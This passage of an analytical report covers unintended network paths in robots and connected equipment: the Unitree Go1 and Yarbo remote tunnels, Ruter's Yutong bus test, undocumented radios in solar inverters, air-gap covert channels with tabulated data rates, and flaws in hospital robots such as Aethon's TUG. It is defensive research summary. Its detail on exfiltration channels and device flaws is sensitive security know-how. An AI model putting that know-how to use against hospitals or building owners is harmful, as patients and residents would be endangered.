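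SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service at some point, but only two were active when the researchers checked. The researchers could open the live camera on active robots without logging in. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some time. Nobody has shown that an intruder used the tunnel to enter a university's network.

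The researchers told Unitree of their suspicions in a Twitter message in December 2023. They published in March 2025, and Unitree cancelled the key within days. Unitree says it shut down the whole service on 29 March, about two years after it stopped making the Go1. AHA! advised owners to disable the program on the robot as well, because a new key would reopen the path.

Unitree calls the problem a vulnerability and denies that it was a back door, in a statement printed in full in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The company says the service existed to demonstrate remote control to customers, that hackers obtained the key illegally, and that a Go1 stays offline unless its owner connects it. It also argues that it hid nothing, because an owner who logs in to the robot's computer can see the program's files. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US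 House committee on China, called the flaw "intentional".

Makris and Finisterre did not claim to know whether the access was intentional. They found an unfinished payment page and the remains of an older tunnel program, which look more like an abandoned product than a spying operation. A company planning to spy would probably have hidden its program better. But Unitree's point about visible files is weak, because hardly anyone who buys a robot dog searches its program folders. The evidence makes carelessness seem more likely but doesn't rule out intent. Makris later told IEEE Spectrum that "both answers are equally bad", and in either case the owner's network was open to anyone who held the key.

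In May 2026 Makris published similar findings about garden robots from Yarbo. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), owners could not turn off the remote access in the settings, and it remained after a factory reset. This time the maker accepted the main technical findings. In Yarbo's published reply (2026), co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann traced them to old support and maintenance features, one of which restored certain files if an owner deleted them. Kohlmann said it was meant to protect essential files from accidental deletion. That precaution is sensible for most software, but not for a remote link the owner is trying to remove.

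Yarbo disabled the tunnels and reset the robots' shared passwords. It promised that staff would need the owner's permission for future access and that the system would log it. Kohlmann went further in The Verge's *Yarbo remove robot lawn mower backdoor* (2026), saying the robots would have no tunnel unless an owner chose to install a temporary one. The Verge warned that outsiders might find it hard to check whether Yarbo had kept that promise.

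### The Oslo bus test

Owners can examine their machines themselves. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region tested two of its own vehicles in the summer of 2025. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from VDL in the Netherlands. Ruter announced the results that October.

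ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that Ruter tested the buses inside a mountain, where all radio communication was blocked, so that engineers could study them without outside interference. The engineers checked whether the cameras could send pictures out and whether the manufacturer could affect the bus through its link for updates and diagnosis.

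The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive updates by radio, so a technician had to plug in to change its software. The Yutong bus had a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or put it out of action. Newsday (2025) carried a news agency report that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", which is stronger than Ruter's wording. Ruter did not report that anyone had stopped a bus this way.

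Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's statement that its communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, drive or brakes, and that remote updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Part of this is compatible with Ruter's finding, since a bus that loses power will stop even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. The claim that updates affect only those functions is harder to reconcile with it. Ruter had the bus to examine and no obvious reason to make its own new fleet look bad, so its account is more credible, but a demonstration would have settled the matter.

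The test also showed that the bus had only one route between its important systems and the outside world, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter began installing equipment that delays incoming signals so that its staff can inspect the maker's updates and control when they reach the bus.

A hospital could test a delivery robot in much the same way. It would first put the robot in a shielded room and note every network it tries to join, including mobile networks. Next it would let the robot connect through equipment the hospital controls, and record which servers the robot contacts and how much data it sends. Finally it would ask the maker to run a normal support session, with an update if possible, and compare the robot's software and settings before and after. The last stage matters most for an embedded AI system, because an update can replace its model.

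Such a test could miss a link that opens only once a month. An update installed a week later could also add a new link, so the hospital would need to repeat at least part of the test after major updates. Few care homes could afford this alone, but every buyer of a given robot could use the same result, so a health service or a group of homes might reasonably pay for it.

### Radios in solar inverters

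Yutong openly described the mobile link in its bus. In May 2025, Reuters reported a more alarming case involving solar inverters, which convert the current from panels or batteries into the kind that buildings use. According to the version in TechCentral, makers build inverters to allow remote updates and maintenance, and electricity companies usually put them behind a firewall. US experts had reportedly found communication devices in some Chinese inverters that the product documents did not list, and mobile radios in some batteries. Such a radio could bypass the firewall. Facilities Dive said this could matter to managers of buildings with their own solar panels or battery storage.

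The story relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

Official warnings then made the claim look better established. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) describes an August note in which the US highway agency repeated that investigators had discovered undocumented radios in some foreign inverters and battery management systems. The note may have relied on the same discoveries as the Reuters story, in which case it added no independent evidence. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) cited the Reuters story directly. A Danish trade group said that reports of suspicious components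 in Denmark, which had seemed to support the claim, were unrelated to the American reports or to solar equipment.

On 28 January 2026, a day before the railway alert, pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) gave the results of a US government analysis. Reuters saw the government's report in February and wrote that the Department of Energy had found no evidence of malicious communication equipment in Chinese-made inverters. The department gave the report to some energy companies but did not publish it.

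AllMind's *US probe finds no evidence of spyware in Chinese power inverters*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, puts the sample at roughly 30 inverters. Two differed from their documentation, and the investigators judged both differences unintentional and harmless. If the number is right, the result counts against a widespread practice but not against a rare one. Suppose one inverter in ten had a malicious radio. The chance that a random sample of 30 would contain none is:

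0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04, or 4%

If only one in a hundred had such a radio, the chance of missing it would be about 74%. The published accounts also concern inverters, and neither confirm nor refute the claim about batteries.

There is little public evidence of a deliberate threat, and slightly more that some equipment doesn't match its documentation. An undocumented radio can create an unintended network path even if an engineer left it in place because that was cheaper than redesigning the circuit board.

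On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made inverters with remote communication from receiving the approval they need for sale. Models that already have approval can still be sold, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The FCC's explanation, quoted in PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters*, also refers to foreign-produced "advanced robotic" devices. The ban does not make a building that already has such an inverter safer, and the building's manager would still have to find out whether the inverter contains a radio.

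### Keeping the link but limiting it

Maintenance links also deliver security fixes, so these cases do not show that owners should cut all of them. Yarbo had to ask owners to put their robots online to receive the update that fixed its remote access. No one can update the VDL bus by radio. If a serious flaw turned up in a fleet of 300 such buses and each took an hour to update by hand, one technician would need about eight weeks. A hospital with robots on several sites would face the same choice between a link that someone might abuse and flaws that stay open for longer.

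Having a remote link doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it to fix security flaws, however. 24x7 Magazine reports on another Claroty analysis, which covered more than 125,000 pieces of industrial equipment. Among the critical machines that outsiders could reach remotely, 36% had at least one known exploited vulnerability.

The usual proposal is brokered access, a stricter form of the guarded intermediary that the NCSC recommends. The contractor has no standing connection to the equipment. An engineer who needs to work on a robot logs in to the intermediary with a second proof of identity and describes the work. Somebody on site approves the session for a limited time, such as one hour. The intermediary connects the engineer to that robot only, records the session and ends it when the time is up.

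The SANS Institute argues that identity checks alone are not enough, because they establish who has connected but not what that person then does. Recording the session helps a hospital see which settings changed. Requiring live approval lets a nurse move a patient away from a robot before an engineer tests its motors.

Brokered access would have made the Target theft harder, because a stolen password would not have been enough and the session would have led only to the billing system. It would not have stopped the Go1's tunnel, which never passed through anything the owner controlled, and it would not stop a mobile modem like the one in the Hookii mower. Such connections have to be blocked or removed before a broker can control remote access, and for some products only the maker can do that.

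Few industrial sites have fully adopted these controls. In Christopher's survey, 23% had fully implemented brokered sessions, 13% session recording and 8% live approval. The most common obstacle was a lack of time, money or staff, which 60% mentioned, followed by old equipment that doesn't work with the new controls. The intermediary is also one more computer to keep updated, and an intruder who took it over could reach everything behind it.

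Live approval will be especially hard for a care home with two people on duty at night. If the heating fails in January, they will approve any request that seems to come from the heating firm. A simpler arrangement might suit the home better. The contractor's router stays switched off until the firm rings, then the manager turns it on and a timer cuts the power two hours later. The timer prevents anyone from getting in later through a router that staff forgot to turn off, but this arrangement doesn't record or check what the engineer does.

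## Side channels: sound, light, heat and stray radio signals

A robot with its Wi-Fi disabled and its contractor's router switched off still hums, shows lights, warms the air and gives off faint radio noise, some of which another device may be able to sense. A side channel is a physical effect like these that can carry data, although nobody built it as a network. It can connect an "air-gapped" machine, meaning one with no network connection, to another device without passing through a firewall.

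### Leaks and deliberate signals

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for devices that connect to the nervous system, distinguishes between reading a leak from a device that is working normally and using a covert channel, in which hostile software on the device deliberately sends data through the physical effect. News reports often blur this distinction. Reading a leak requires only the right equipment and a place close enough to use it, while a covert channel also requires compromising the device.

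The sound of a robot's motors can reveal what it is doing. In *Fingerprinting Robot Movements via Acoustic Side Channel*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) recorded a small desktop robot arm using a phone placed between 30 centimetres and a metre away. Their software identified individual movements with about 75% accuracy. It reconstructed whole warehouse tasks with about 62% accuracy overall, but was almost always right about the more complex ones, such as packing. When they compressed the recordings as internet calls do, accuracy on individual movements rose to about 90%. An eavesdropper might therefore learn as much from a video call as from a phone in the room.

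Shah and colleagues worry that the sound of a surgical robot could reveal which operation a patient had, especially to someone who also knew the admission times. They didn't test a surgical robot, and a larger machine in a noisy operating theatre could give quite different results. *WaveVerif* (2025) proposes using robot sounds defensively, with a microphone beside the robot to check that its movements match its instructions. This could work even if someone has tampered with the robot's own reports.

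An observer can also cause a leak by aiming a radio signal at a device. In *Active electromagnetic data exfiltration from various home/office devices*, Laskov (2026) summarises Chinese research that used this method on ordinary devices. The researchers recovered sound from headphones up to 30 metres away and from a landline phone up to 3 metres away. They could also tell whether a smart fan was running from 10 metres away and how bright a smart lamp was from 5 metres away. Encryption doesn't prevent the headphone leak, because the sound escapes after the headphones have decoded it. In *Researchers can make headphones leak audio through a wall*, Amir (2026) cautions that the 30-metre figure comes with caveats. These leaks reveal what a device is doing at that moment, but they don't let the observer choose a file and copy it.

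### How much a covert channel can carry

Much of the published work on covert channels comes from Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) lists channels that use sound, radio, magnetic fields, light, heat and vibration. *SPECTER* (October 2026) adds one that uses the power supply to USB devices.

All of these channels depend on hostile software already running on the isolated machine. Guri's overview lists infecting the machine as the first step of the attack. The software might arrive on a USB stick, through a supplier or with an insider's help.

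The data rates vary enormously. One megabyte, roughly a short document with a picture or two, is eight million bits. At one bit per second it takes about 93 days to send. *RAMBO* (2024), another of Guri's studies, reported a radio channel of 1,000 bits per second:

8,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

The table applies the same calculation to other published rates. *BitWhisper* (Guri, Monitz, Mirski and Elovici, 2015) introduced the heat channel. The smartwatch figures come from *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025). *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) sent stray radio signals from a video cable to ordinary LoRa receivers, the long-range, low-power radios that some building sensors use. *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) reports the fastest channel, and its comparison of earlier work supplies the figures for heat, magnetic fields, keyboard lights and LoRa.

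| Medium | Bits per second | Distance | Time for one megabyte | What had to be in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat between computers | 0.002 | 0.4 m | About 127 years | Hostile software on both computers |
| Magnetic field | 40 | 1 m | About 56 hours | Hostile software and a sensor beside the computer |
| Ultrasound to a smartwatch | Up to 50 | Just over 6 m | About 44 hours | Hostile software on the computer and the watch |
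| Keyboard lights | 3,330 | 9 m | About 40 minutes | Hostile software and a receiver in view of the lights |
| Stray radio to LoRa receivers | 21,600 | 87.5 m | About 6 minutes | Hostile software and a receiver in range |
| Stray radio, *TrojPix* | 8.1 million at peak | 20 m | About 1 second | Hostile software, a connected monitor and radio equipment in range |
| Unitree G1's cloud connection | 1.03 million | No fixed limit | About 8 seconds | An ordinary network connection |

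The G1's rate probably applies only to its short bursts of traffic, but it is still a fair guide to what the connection can carry. Until recently, every covert channel in Zhang and colleagues' comparison was slower than that, most by a factor of several hundred or more.

*TrojPix*, which a team at Shandong University presented in 2026, showed that such channels are not always slow. A one-megabyte file travelled 10 metres in 4.13 seconds with no errors. A 30-centimetre concrete wall barely affected reception, and extra shielding around the cable left more than 91% of the bits correct. Fifty volunteers compared the screen with and without the hidden signal, and none noticed a difference.

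Press coverage also gave a range of 208 metres, but the team measured the top speed and the longest range separately, according to The Hacker News' *New TrojPix Attack Leaks Data From Air-Gapped Systems via Video Cable Emissions* (2026). The team recovered one complete packet of data at 208 metres outdoors. The tests used desktop monitors, so the result applies more directly to the computer at a nurses' station than to a robot.

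The smartwatch figures need a similar correction. With a laptop as the sender, Guri found one bit in eight wrong at 50 bits per second and 6 metres, but no errors out to 9 metres at 5 bits per second. Nearly all the published error rates are multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each test sent only about 24 bits. That is enough to show that the channel exists, but not how reliable it is.

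A low data rate protects large files better than small secrets. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds at 50 bits per second. Even the heat channel could send one in a day and a half if both computers stayed in place.

### Signals into an isolated device

A channel into a device would let an outsider direct hostile software already there, for example by telling it when to act. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) lists earlier work that sent 166 bits per second to a microphone over 8 metres and 100 bits per second to a camera over 130 metres, using infrared light. Instructions to such software can be very short, and at either rate a 16-bit instruction would arrive in a fraction of a second.

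Removing the microphone and camera may not solve this, because Staat and colleagues found that circuit boards with no radio can still pick up radio signals. All 14 devices they examined did so, including a drone and several hardware wallets, which store the keys to cryptocurrency. The researchers also sent data to a development board over 20 metres at 1,000 bits per second, without a clear line of sight. Their standard sensitivity test placed the antenna only a metre from the device, so the results don't show that all 14 products would receive messages at longer distances. They also assumed that an attacker could already run low-level code on the device and knew its design.

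*HVACKer* (Mirsky, Guri and Elovici, 2017) proposes that an intruder who controlled a building's internet-connected air-conditioning system could send commands to isolated computers by changing the room temperature. The intruder would send the commands at night, when nobody was there to feel the difference. The computers would have to be infected beforehand, and the channel runs in one direction only. It is slow and awkward, but it would cross a boundary where most network plans show no connection.

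### What robots change

Guri's most effective remedy for sound channels is to remove or disable a computer's speakers and microphones. Removing the microphones alone isn't enough, since *MOSQUITO* (2018) showed that two pairs of headphones could exchange data three metres apart. An office computer can do without sound, but a care home's companion robot can't, because residents talk to it. A delivery robot needs its cameras to avoid people and its lights and speaker to warn them.

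A robot could also receive data from somebody else's isolated machine. Guri, Bykhovsky and Elovici (2020), in *BRIGHTNESS*, found that a security camera, phone or webcam could pick up changes in a screen's brightness too small for people to notice. A robot's camera is the same kind of device. If the robot still had Wi-Fi, it could then use it to pass the data on.

Movement can help or hinder a robot's reception. In the *SmartAttack* tests with a powered loudspeaker, the signal was about 70 times stronger relative to the background noise at 1 metre than at 9. A robot could gain that advantage by moving closer, without anyone carrying it. But a robot passing the loudspeaker at one metre per second would stay within 6 metres for at most 12 seconds, long enough to receive 75 bytes at the watch's top rate. A robot that charged beside the computer for eight hours could collect about 180 kilobytes.

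These calculations assume that a robot would pick up the signal as well as a watch does. Guri found that the watch's reception depended heavily on which way it faced and whether the wearer's body was in the way, and a robot's casing could cause similar problems. Typing noise hardly interfered with the signal, but Guri didn't test noise from a robot's motors and fans.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a covert channel to or from a robot in a working hospital, care home or office. Shah and colleagues used a robot arm on a table, and they studied a leak rather than a covert channel. Staat and colleagues worked in an office and in the basement of an office building, where the walls and coated windows kept out interference from other radios. A busy ward would have people and trolleys in the way, and interference from dozens of other transmitters. The evidence for covert channels in robots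 therefore comes from computers, watches and circuit boards, and it is reasonable to assume that a robot with similar parts would behave similarly.

### Whether anyone has used one

No use of a covert physical channel outside the laboratory has been publicly confirmed. The best survey of real attacks on isolated networks, by the security company ESET (2021), is now five years old. ESET reviewed all 17 sets of attack tools then known and found that every one carried its data on USB drives. All were built for spying, and all targeted Windows, which many robots don't run. ESET mentions "alleged sightings" of more exotic channels but found no case that anyone had publicly analysed and confirmed. In one such claim, from 2013, researchers said they had found malware that used ultrasound to communicate between laptops (*Fansmitter*, 2016).

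TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how a group called GoldenJackal later stole data from isolated government systems at least three times, again using USB drives.

This record has a serious gap, which ESET admits. Security companies discover most attacks through reports that their products send from customers' machines, and a machine on an isolated network can't send them. Governments may also know more than they publish. Wyden and Brown (2026), two members of the US Congress, released a research memo on TEMPEST, the National Security Agency's code name for the risk that someone outside could read a device's emissions. Capitol Releases' *Wyden, Brown Call on Federal Watchdog to Investigate Risks* cites a declassified history that dates the discovery of such leaks to more than 80 years ago, and says that much about them remains secret. The lack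 of public cases is decent evidence that ordinary criminals don't use covert channels, since USB sticks and weak passwords work well for them, but it is much weaker evidence that intelligence agencies don't.

### What isolation can promise

ESET argues that defenders should block the methods attackers are known to use before worrying about theoretical ones. On this view, side channels matter mainly to military sites, intelligence agencies and others with secrets that attackers would make an unusual effort to steal. ESET sells products that protect against the ordinary methods, but its advice follows from its evidence. A care home can cheaply control which USB drives staff plug in, while shielding a room is expensive, and Guri notes that magnetic fields can pass through a shielded enclosure anyway.

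Other defences cause particular problems in hospitals. Jamming ultrasound could interfere with medical sensors, and monitoring for it produces false alarms because ordinary equipment also emits ultrasound. For video cables, SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) suggests fibre-optic links, but gives top priority to keeping hostile software off the machine.

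Guri concludes that an air gap does not completely protect the information behind it. Staat and colleagues similarly argue that an engineer can't rule out radio reception just because a device has no radio. Wyden and Brown extend the concern beyond secret sites, asking whether the makers of consumer electronics have adequate defences. If these critics are right, isolation depends on how fast data can cross the gap, over what distance and what resources the attacker needs, and no one can guarantee that the rate is zero in any building.

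ESET's order of priorities is sensible for most hospitals and care homes, because measures that keep hostile software off a device also prevent every covert channel described here. The exception is a device that is already compromised. Suppose a hospital finds hostile software on a delivery robot, takes the robot off the Wi-Fi and leaves it running in a corridor until the maker's engineer arrives. The hostile software, which is the hardest precondition for a covert channel, is already in place, and the robot still has its speaker, lights and cameras. Unless investigators need the robot running, staff can close all these channels by shutting it down and disconnecting its battery.

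## What tests and incidents in hospitals, care homes and offices show

Most of the side-channel experiments took place in laboratories. Evidence from working buildings is harder to find and less tidy, because few owners let outsiders test their networks and even fewer let them publish the results. Hospitals have the fullest public record, and the best-documented hospital case involves robots that were already delivering medicines.

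### The Aethon TUG delivery robots

The American company Aethon makes the TUG, a wheeled robot that carries medicines, collects meal trays and moves supplies. According to Cynerio's *JekyllBot:5* (2022), hundreds of hospitals were using TUGs, with thousands of the robots in North America, Europe and Asia. Cynerio, which sells security products for hospitals, came across the robots' flaws while installing its products for a customer.

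Late in 2021, a Cynerio researcher noticed odd network traffic that seemed to involve the hospital's lift and door sensors. The researcher traced it from a lift to a server with an open web page that showed the robots' status, maps of the hospital, and pictures and video from the robots' cameras. The server directs the whole fleet and constantly exchanges data with the robots, the lift control panels and the computers staff use to follow the robots' progress.

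The Aethon TUG Home Base Server ran its security checks in the visitor's web browser, which the visitor controls. An intruder could therefore skip the checks, and the server would carry out whatever it received. Asher Brass and Daniel Brodie of Cynerio reported five flaws to the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The severity scores below, out of ten, come from CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*.

| Flaw | What an outsider could do | Score |
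|---|---|---|
| No check on who could manage accounts | Create an administrator's account, and change or delete other people's | 8.2 |
| No check on who could read account data | Obtain staff passwords in scrambled form | 8.2 |
| A control channel open to anyone | Steer robots, cancel their jobs, make them call lifts and open their medicine drawers | 9.8 |
| Unsafe handling of text on the reports page | Run hostile code in a staff member's browser | 7.6 |
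| Unsafe handling of text on the load page | The same | 7.6 |

Cynerio called all five flaws critical, but only one scores 9.0 or higher, the threshold for critical on the standard scale. It also wrote that an attack needed no action by a user, whereas CISA scored the last two flaws on the assumption that a member of staff opens the affected page. These claims make the flaws sound a little worse than they were, but correcting them doesn't change the main finding.

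The researchers created accounts, looked through the robots' cameras and sent the robots commands. They found ways an intruder could interfere with lifts, doors and medicine deliveries, but say they did not try most of them because doing so would have been dangerous. Cynerio also lists access to medical records among the risks. Its account of the tests describes camera images, maps and robot data but gives no example of a patient's record, although an image of someone in a hospital bed is also private information.

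The robots at the customer's hospital were not connected to the internet, so an intruder would first have needed access to the hospital's own network. A laptop connected to that network would have been enough. Cynerio then searched for other hospitals and found several, in the US and elsewhere, whose servers anyone could reach from the internet. These servers normally belong on an internal network, so the paths were probably unintended. Cynerio writes that it "could leverage" the flaws to control those robots from its own laboratory, but it is unclear whether it moved any of them. It warned the hospitals.

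Aethon removed the flaws in version 24 of the software, and Cynerio waited for the fixes before publishing. Some hospitals also needed new firmware and an operating system update for their robots. Where Aethon knew vulnerable robots were exposed, it changed the hospital's firewall to block public access while the updates went out. Blocking access first made sense because a firewall rule takes minutes and new firmware for a fleet can take weeks. CISA records that Aethon checked every site for an active firewall. HC3's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department's security centre, passed the warning to hospitals on 13 April 2022.

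Nobody has publicly reported an attack on a TUG through these flaws. CISA said only that it knew of no publicly available code for exploiting them, and an intruder could have written some privately. Cynerio also believed that hospitals most likely could not install monitoring software on the robots, so an intrusion before 2022 might have left little evidence.

### The MiR mobile robots

Two years earlier, Alias Robotics had published a group of flaws in robots from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which factories and some hospitals use to move goods. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10269* (2020) describes a fixed password on the robot's own wireless access point, and GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) describes another on its control page. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020) explains that anyone on the robot's network, wired or wireless, could therefore copy all the data in its database, including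 indoor maps.

In a hospital, that would let a visitor's laptop reach the robot's maps without using the hospital's Wi-Fi. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) is more worrying for people nearby, because it describes a factory-default password on the robot's safety controller that would let an intruder switch off safety features.

These entries describe products, so they can't show that any hospital was exposed. Alias is authorised to issue catalogue numbers and issued these itself, so the entries are not independent confirmation. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10275* (2020), on the robots' weak access tokens, lists MiR100 software up to version 2.8.1.1 as affected. A later version may have fixed the flaw, or the testers may have had no newer version to examine. A hospital that still has one of these robots would have to ask MiR which is the case.

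### The Contec patient monitor

On 30 January 2025, CISA warned hospitals about the CMS8000, a bedside monitor from the Chinese company Contec. The monitor has no AI, but a bedside monitor with AI would probably use the same network.

CISA's testers found a fixed internet address in the Contec monitor's software. The monitor could download files from that address and overwrite its own software with them without checking what they were, a function CISA called a back door. It also sent patient data to the address, which belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital.

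Claroty's researchers disagreed within days, concluding that the cause was probably insecure design. They found the same address in manuals for the monitor, which told hospitals to assign it to their central monitoring station, the computer on which nurses watch several patients at once. The data would go to that station if a hospital followed the manual, but if it did not and its firewall let the monitor's traffic out, the data would go to whoever held the address on the public internet.

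Claroty's explanation is more convincing, because a spy would be unlikely to publish the address in the manual. Claroty also deserves credit for reaching the less alarming conclusion even though it sells security products. But the two sides disagreed far more about motive than about what the monitor did, and a hospital with a permissive firewall had the same problem under either explanation.

Contec supplied replacement software, but CISA found that it still contained the function. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, told hospitals to unplug the monitor's network cable and switch off its wireless, and to stop using the monitor if they relied on remote monitoring. It knew of no injuries or security incidents connected with the flaw. Claroty advised blocking the address range at the firewall, which stops the monitor from connecting to those addresses but leaves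 it working at the bedside.

### Other hospital tests and audits

A tester who can walk into the building learns things that examining one product can't reveal. SC Media's *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (2026) summarises the experience of Dahvid Schloss, a red teamer (someone who imitates an attacker with the owner's permission). Schloss posed as a new employee and talked his way past a nurse into a restricted records room. He also found that MRI scanners and other critical devices were often on the same network as the guest Wi-Fi, and that patient data crossed that network unencrypted.

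The reported cause was that hospitals put scanner uptime and data speed ahead of security. The summary doesn't include a figure for "often", the name of any hospital or any mention of a repair. The finding is still easy to believe, because official inspectors found missing boundaries between network segments at US veterans' hospitals, even though those hospitals had national rules to follow.

In December 2023 CISA published the results of a two-week test that a large US health organisation had requested. The testers found no significant weakness from the internet, and their phishing emails did not get them in. From inside the network, they used weak passwords and poor settings to take control of the organisation's central account system. A hospital robot with an unintended network path would also start from inside, where this organisation's defences were weak.

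Some testers begin with a target they already know to be vulnerable. IBTimes UK's *How a security researcher easily hacked a hospital and its medical devices* describes how Sergey Lozhkin of the security company Kaspersky found vulnerable medical devices in a public index of internet-connected equipment, then broke into a hospital with its permission. Because the hospital had visible flaws, his success does not show how a test of a typical hospital would turn out.

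Published accounts of real intruders moving from medical devices to other systems are older. *X-ray and MRI machines among devices used as springboards* (Dissent, 2016) relays two reports from TrapX Security. In 2015 the company gave examples of infections that stayed on the device. A year later it described attackers who had used hijacked devices to get around the defences protecting other systems. TrapX did not name the hospitals, so outsiders could not check the cases, and it sold products for catching such intruders. Even so, these cases are closer to evidence of onward movement than anything public about building controllers.

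#### Counting devices from outside

Internet scans produce the largest numbers and some of the most confusing. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports that more than 30 systems in the UK responded to requests sent over the public internet in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The company confirmed only that the systems responded. It did not try to open any patient's records.

Modat, another security company, announced in 2025 that it had found more than a million exposed healthcare devices, including over 77,000 in Great Britain. That is about 2,500 times Rapid7's figure, probably mainly because the companies counted different things. Rapid7 looked for one imaging service at its usual port number. Modat's findings covered more than 70 types of system, from scanners to hospital management software (Imaging Technology News, 2025).

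Modat's national totals also look odd. It counted about 81,000 devices each in Germany and Ireland, though Germany has some fifteen times as many people. Irish hospitals can't plausibly have fifteen times as much exposed equipment per patient as German ones. Ireland has many large cloud data centres, so a good part of its total may be servers outside hospitals. Some of the exposure was certainly real, because Modat's researchers found brain scans with patients' names on them. But the total of a million doesn't measure how many hospital devices an intruder could use.

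*Hakerzy mogą manipulować sprzętem ratującym życie. Polskie szpitale pełne luk* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports that the consultancy Grant Thornton examined the 50 largest public hospitals in Poland from outside. Grant Thornton found 2,209 stolen staff passwords in circulation, from 29 of the hospitals, including some belonging to system administrators. It also found 668 vulnerabilities in the hospitals' internet-facing systems.

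Grant Thornton reported on all 50 hospitals, not only the bad ones, so 58% is a fair measure of the share of large Polish hospitals that had passwords leaked. Some of those passwords will no longer work, and the 668 vulnerabilities may be concentrated in a few hospitals.

The article also cites a Claroty finding that 89% of healthcare organisations have equipment with flaws that ransomware groups exploit. Like Claroty's 75% for building management devices, this is a share of organisations, not of devices. According to the article, security incidents in Polish healthcare rose from 150 in 2021 to 1,441 in 2025. These are reported incidents, so better detection and stricter reporting could account for part of the increase.

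### Care homes

Very little is public about unintended paths in care homes, and the best-known incidents involve office computers. In November 2019, the journalist Brian Krebs reported a ransomware attack on Virtual Care Provider, a Wisconsin company that ran IT services for about 110 nursing homes and other care providers. The homes lost access to records and other systems. The French blood service was later affected in a similar way by a break-in at a refrigeration contractor. Krebs did not mention robots, nurse-call systems or sensors.

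There are several reasons for the lack of published accounts. A home with forty beds seldom has a security specialist who would recognise an intrusion, or the money to hire a tester. Care inspectors look mainly at how staff treat residents and are unlikely to check how the network is wired. In Britain and the EU, a home that loses personal data may have to tell the regulator and the people affected, but it has no general duty to publish how the intruder got in. The US health department publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people, but many homes are too small to appear on it, and an entry that gives the location of the data as "network server" doesn't show how the intruder reached it.

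In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee examined temi, a telepresence robot whose users included hospitals and homes for older people. It carries a screen and camera so that a doctor or relative can visit from afar. The researchers found four flaws that together let an outsider listen in on video calls, take calls meant for someone else and drive the robot around. In a care home, the outsider could have connected through the same video service that residents' relatives used, so nothing unusual would have appeared on the home's own network. The maker fixed the flaws before McAfee published its findings.

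In 2017, the security firm IOActive tested robots from several makers, including Pepper and NAO, two humanoid robots that some care homes have tried with residents. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the tests found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in more than a dozen robots. Fortune (2017) reported the firm's warning that intruders could use such robots to spy on their owners or injure people. IOActive demonstrated the risk of injury on a different kind of machine, an industrial arm from Universal Robots, by switching off its safety features remotely. Pepper is less powerful than a factory arm, but a robot in the wrong place could still cause a frail resident to have a serious fall.

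Neither study took place in a care home. The flaw that let an outsider open the Eiliko companion robot's stored conversations also came to light through an ordinary buyer's machine. Public tests of nurse-call systems and fall sensors in working homes are even harder to find. These systems matter more than the robots in one respect, since a resident who has fallen in the bathroom depends on the signal getting through. So little evidence suggests that nobody knows how exposed care homes are, and it gives no reason to think they are safer than hospitals.

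### Offices

In 2013, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, researchers at the security firm Cylance, found the building management system of Google's Wharf 7 office in Sydney on the internet. It was running an outdated version of a common control program, and they gained administrator access. They could see floor plans and heating and cooling controls, but chose not to operate anything. Google disconnected the system after they reported it. Even a company with security staff as good as Google's can miss such a system, because building controls often belong to the landlord's contractor and the staff may never learn of them.

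In 2016, IBM's security team described a more extensive test, carried out with the consent of a client that managed office buildings in the US. The testers got in through internet-facing equipment at one building, found passwords that also worked elsewhere, and gained access to a central server that controlled several buildings. A reused password joins systems that the designers had kept apart, just as an extra cable would, and no network plan will show it.

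Both cases were demonstrations, but attackers have since done real damage. Dark Reading reported in December 2021 that intruders had locked the operators of an office building in Germany out of its controls. About three-quarters of the devices stopped responding, including light switches, motion detectors and shutter controls, and staff had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. The intruders had entered through an unsecured internet connection and set their own password on the devices. Limes Security, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, recovered the password from one device's memory. As with the French supermarkets, the known damage was to the building's equipment.

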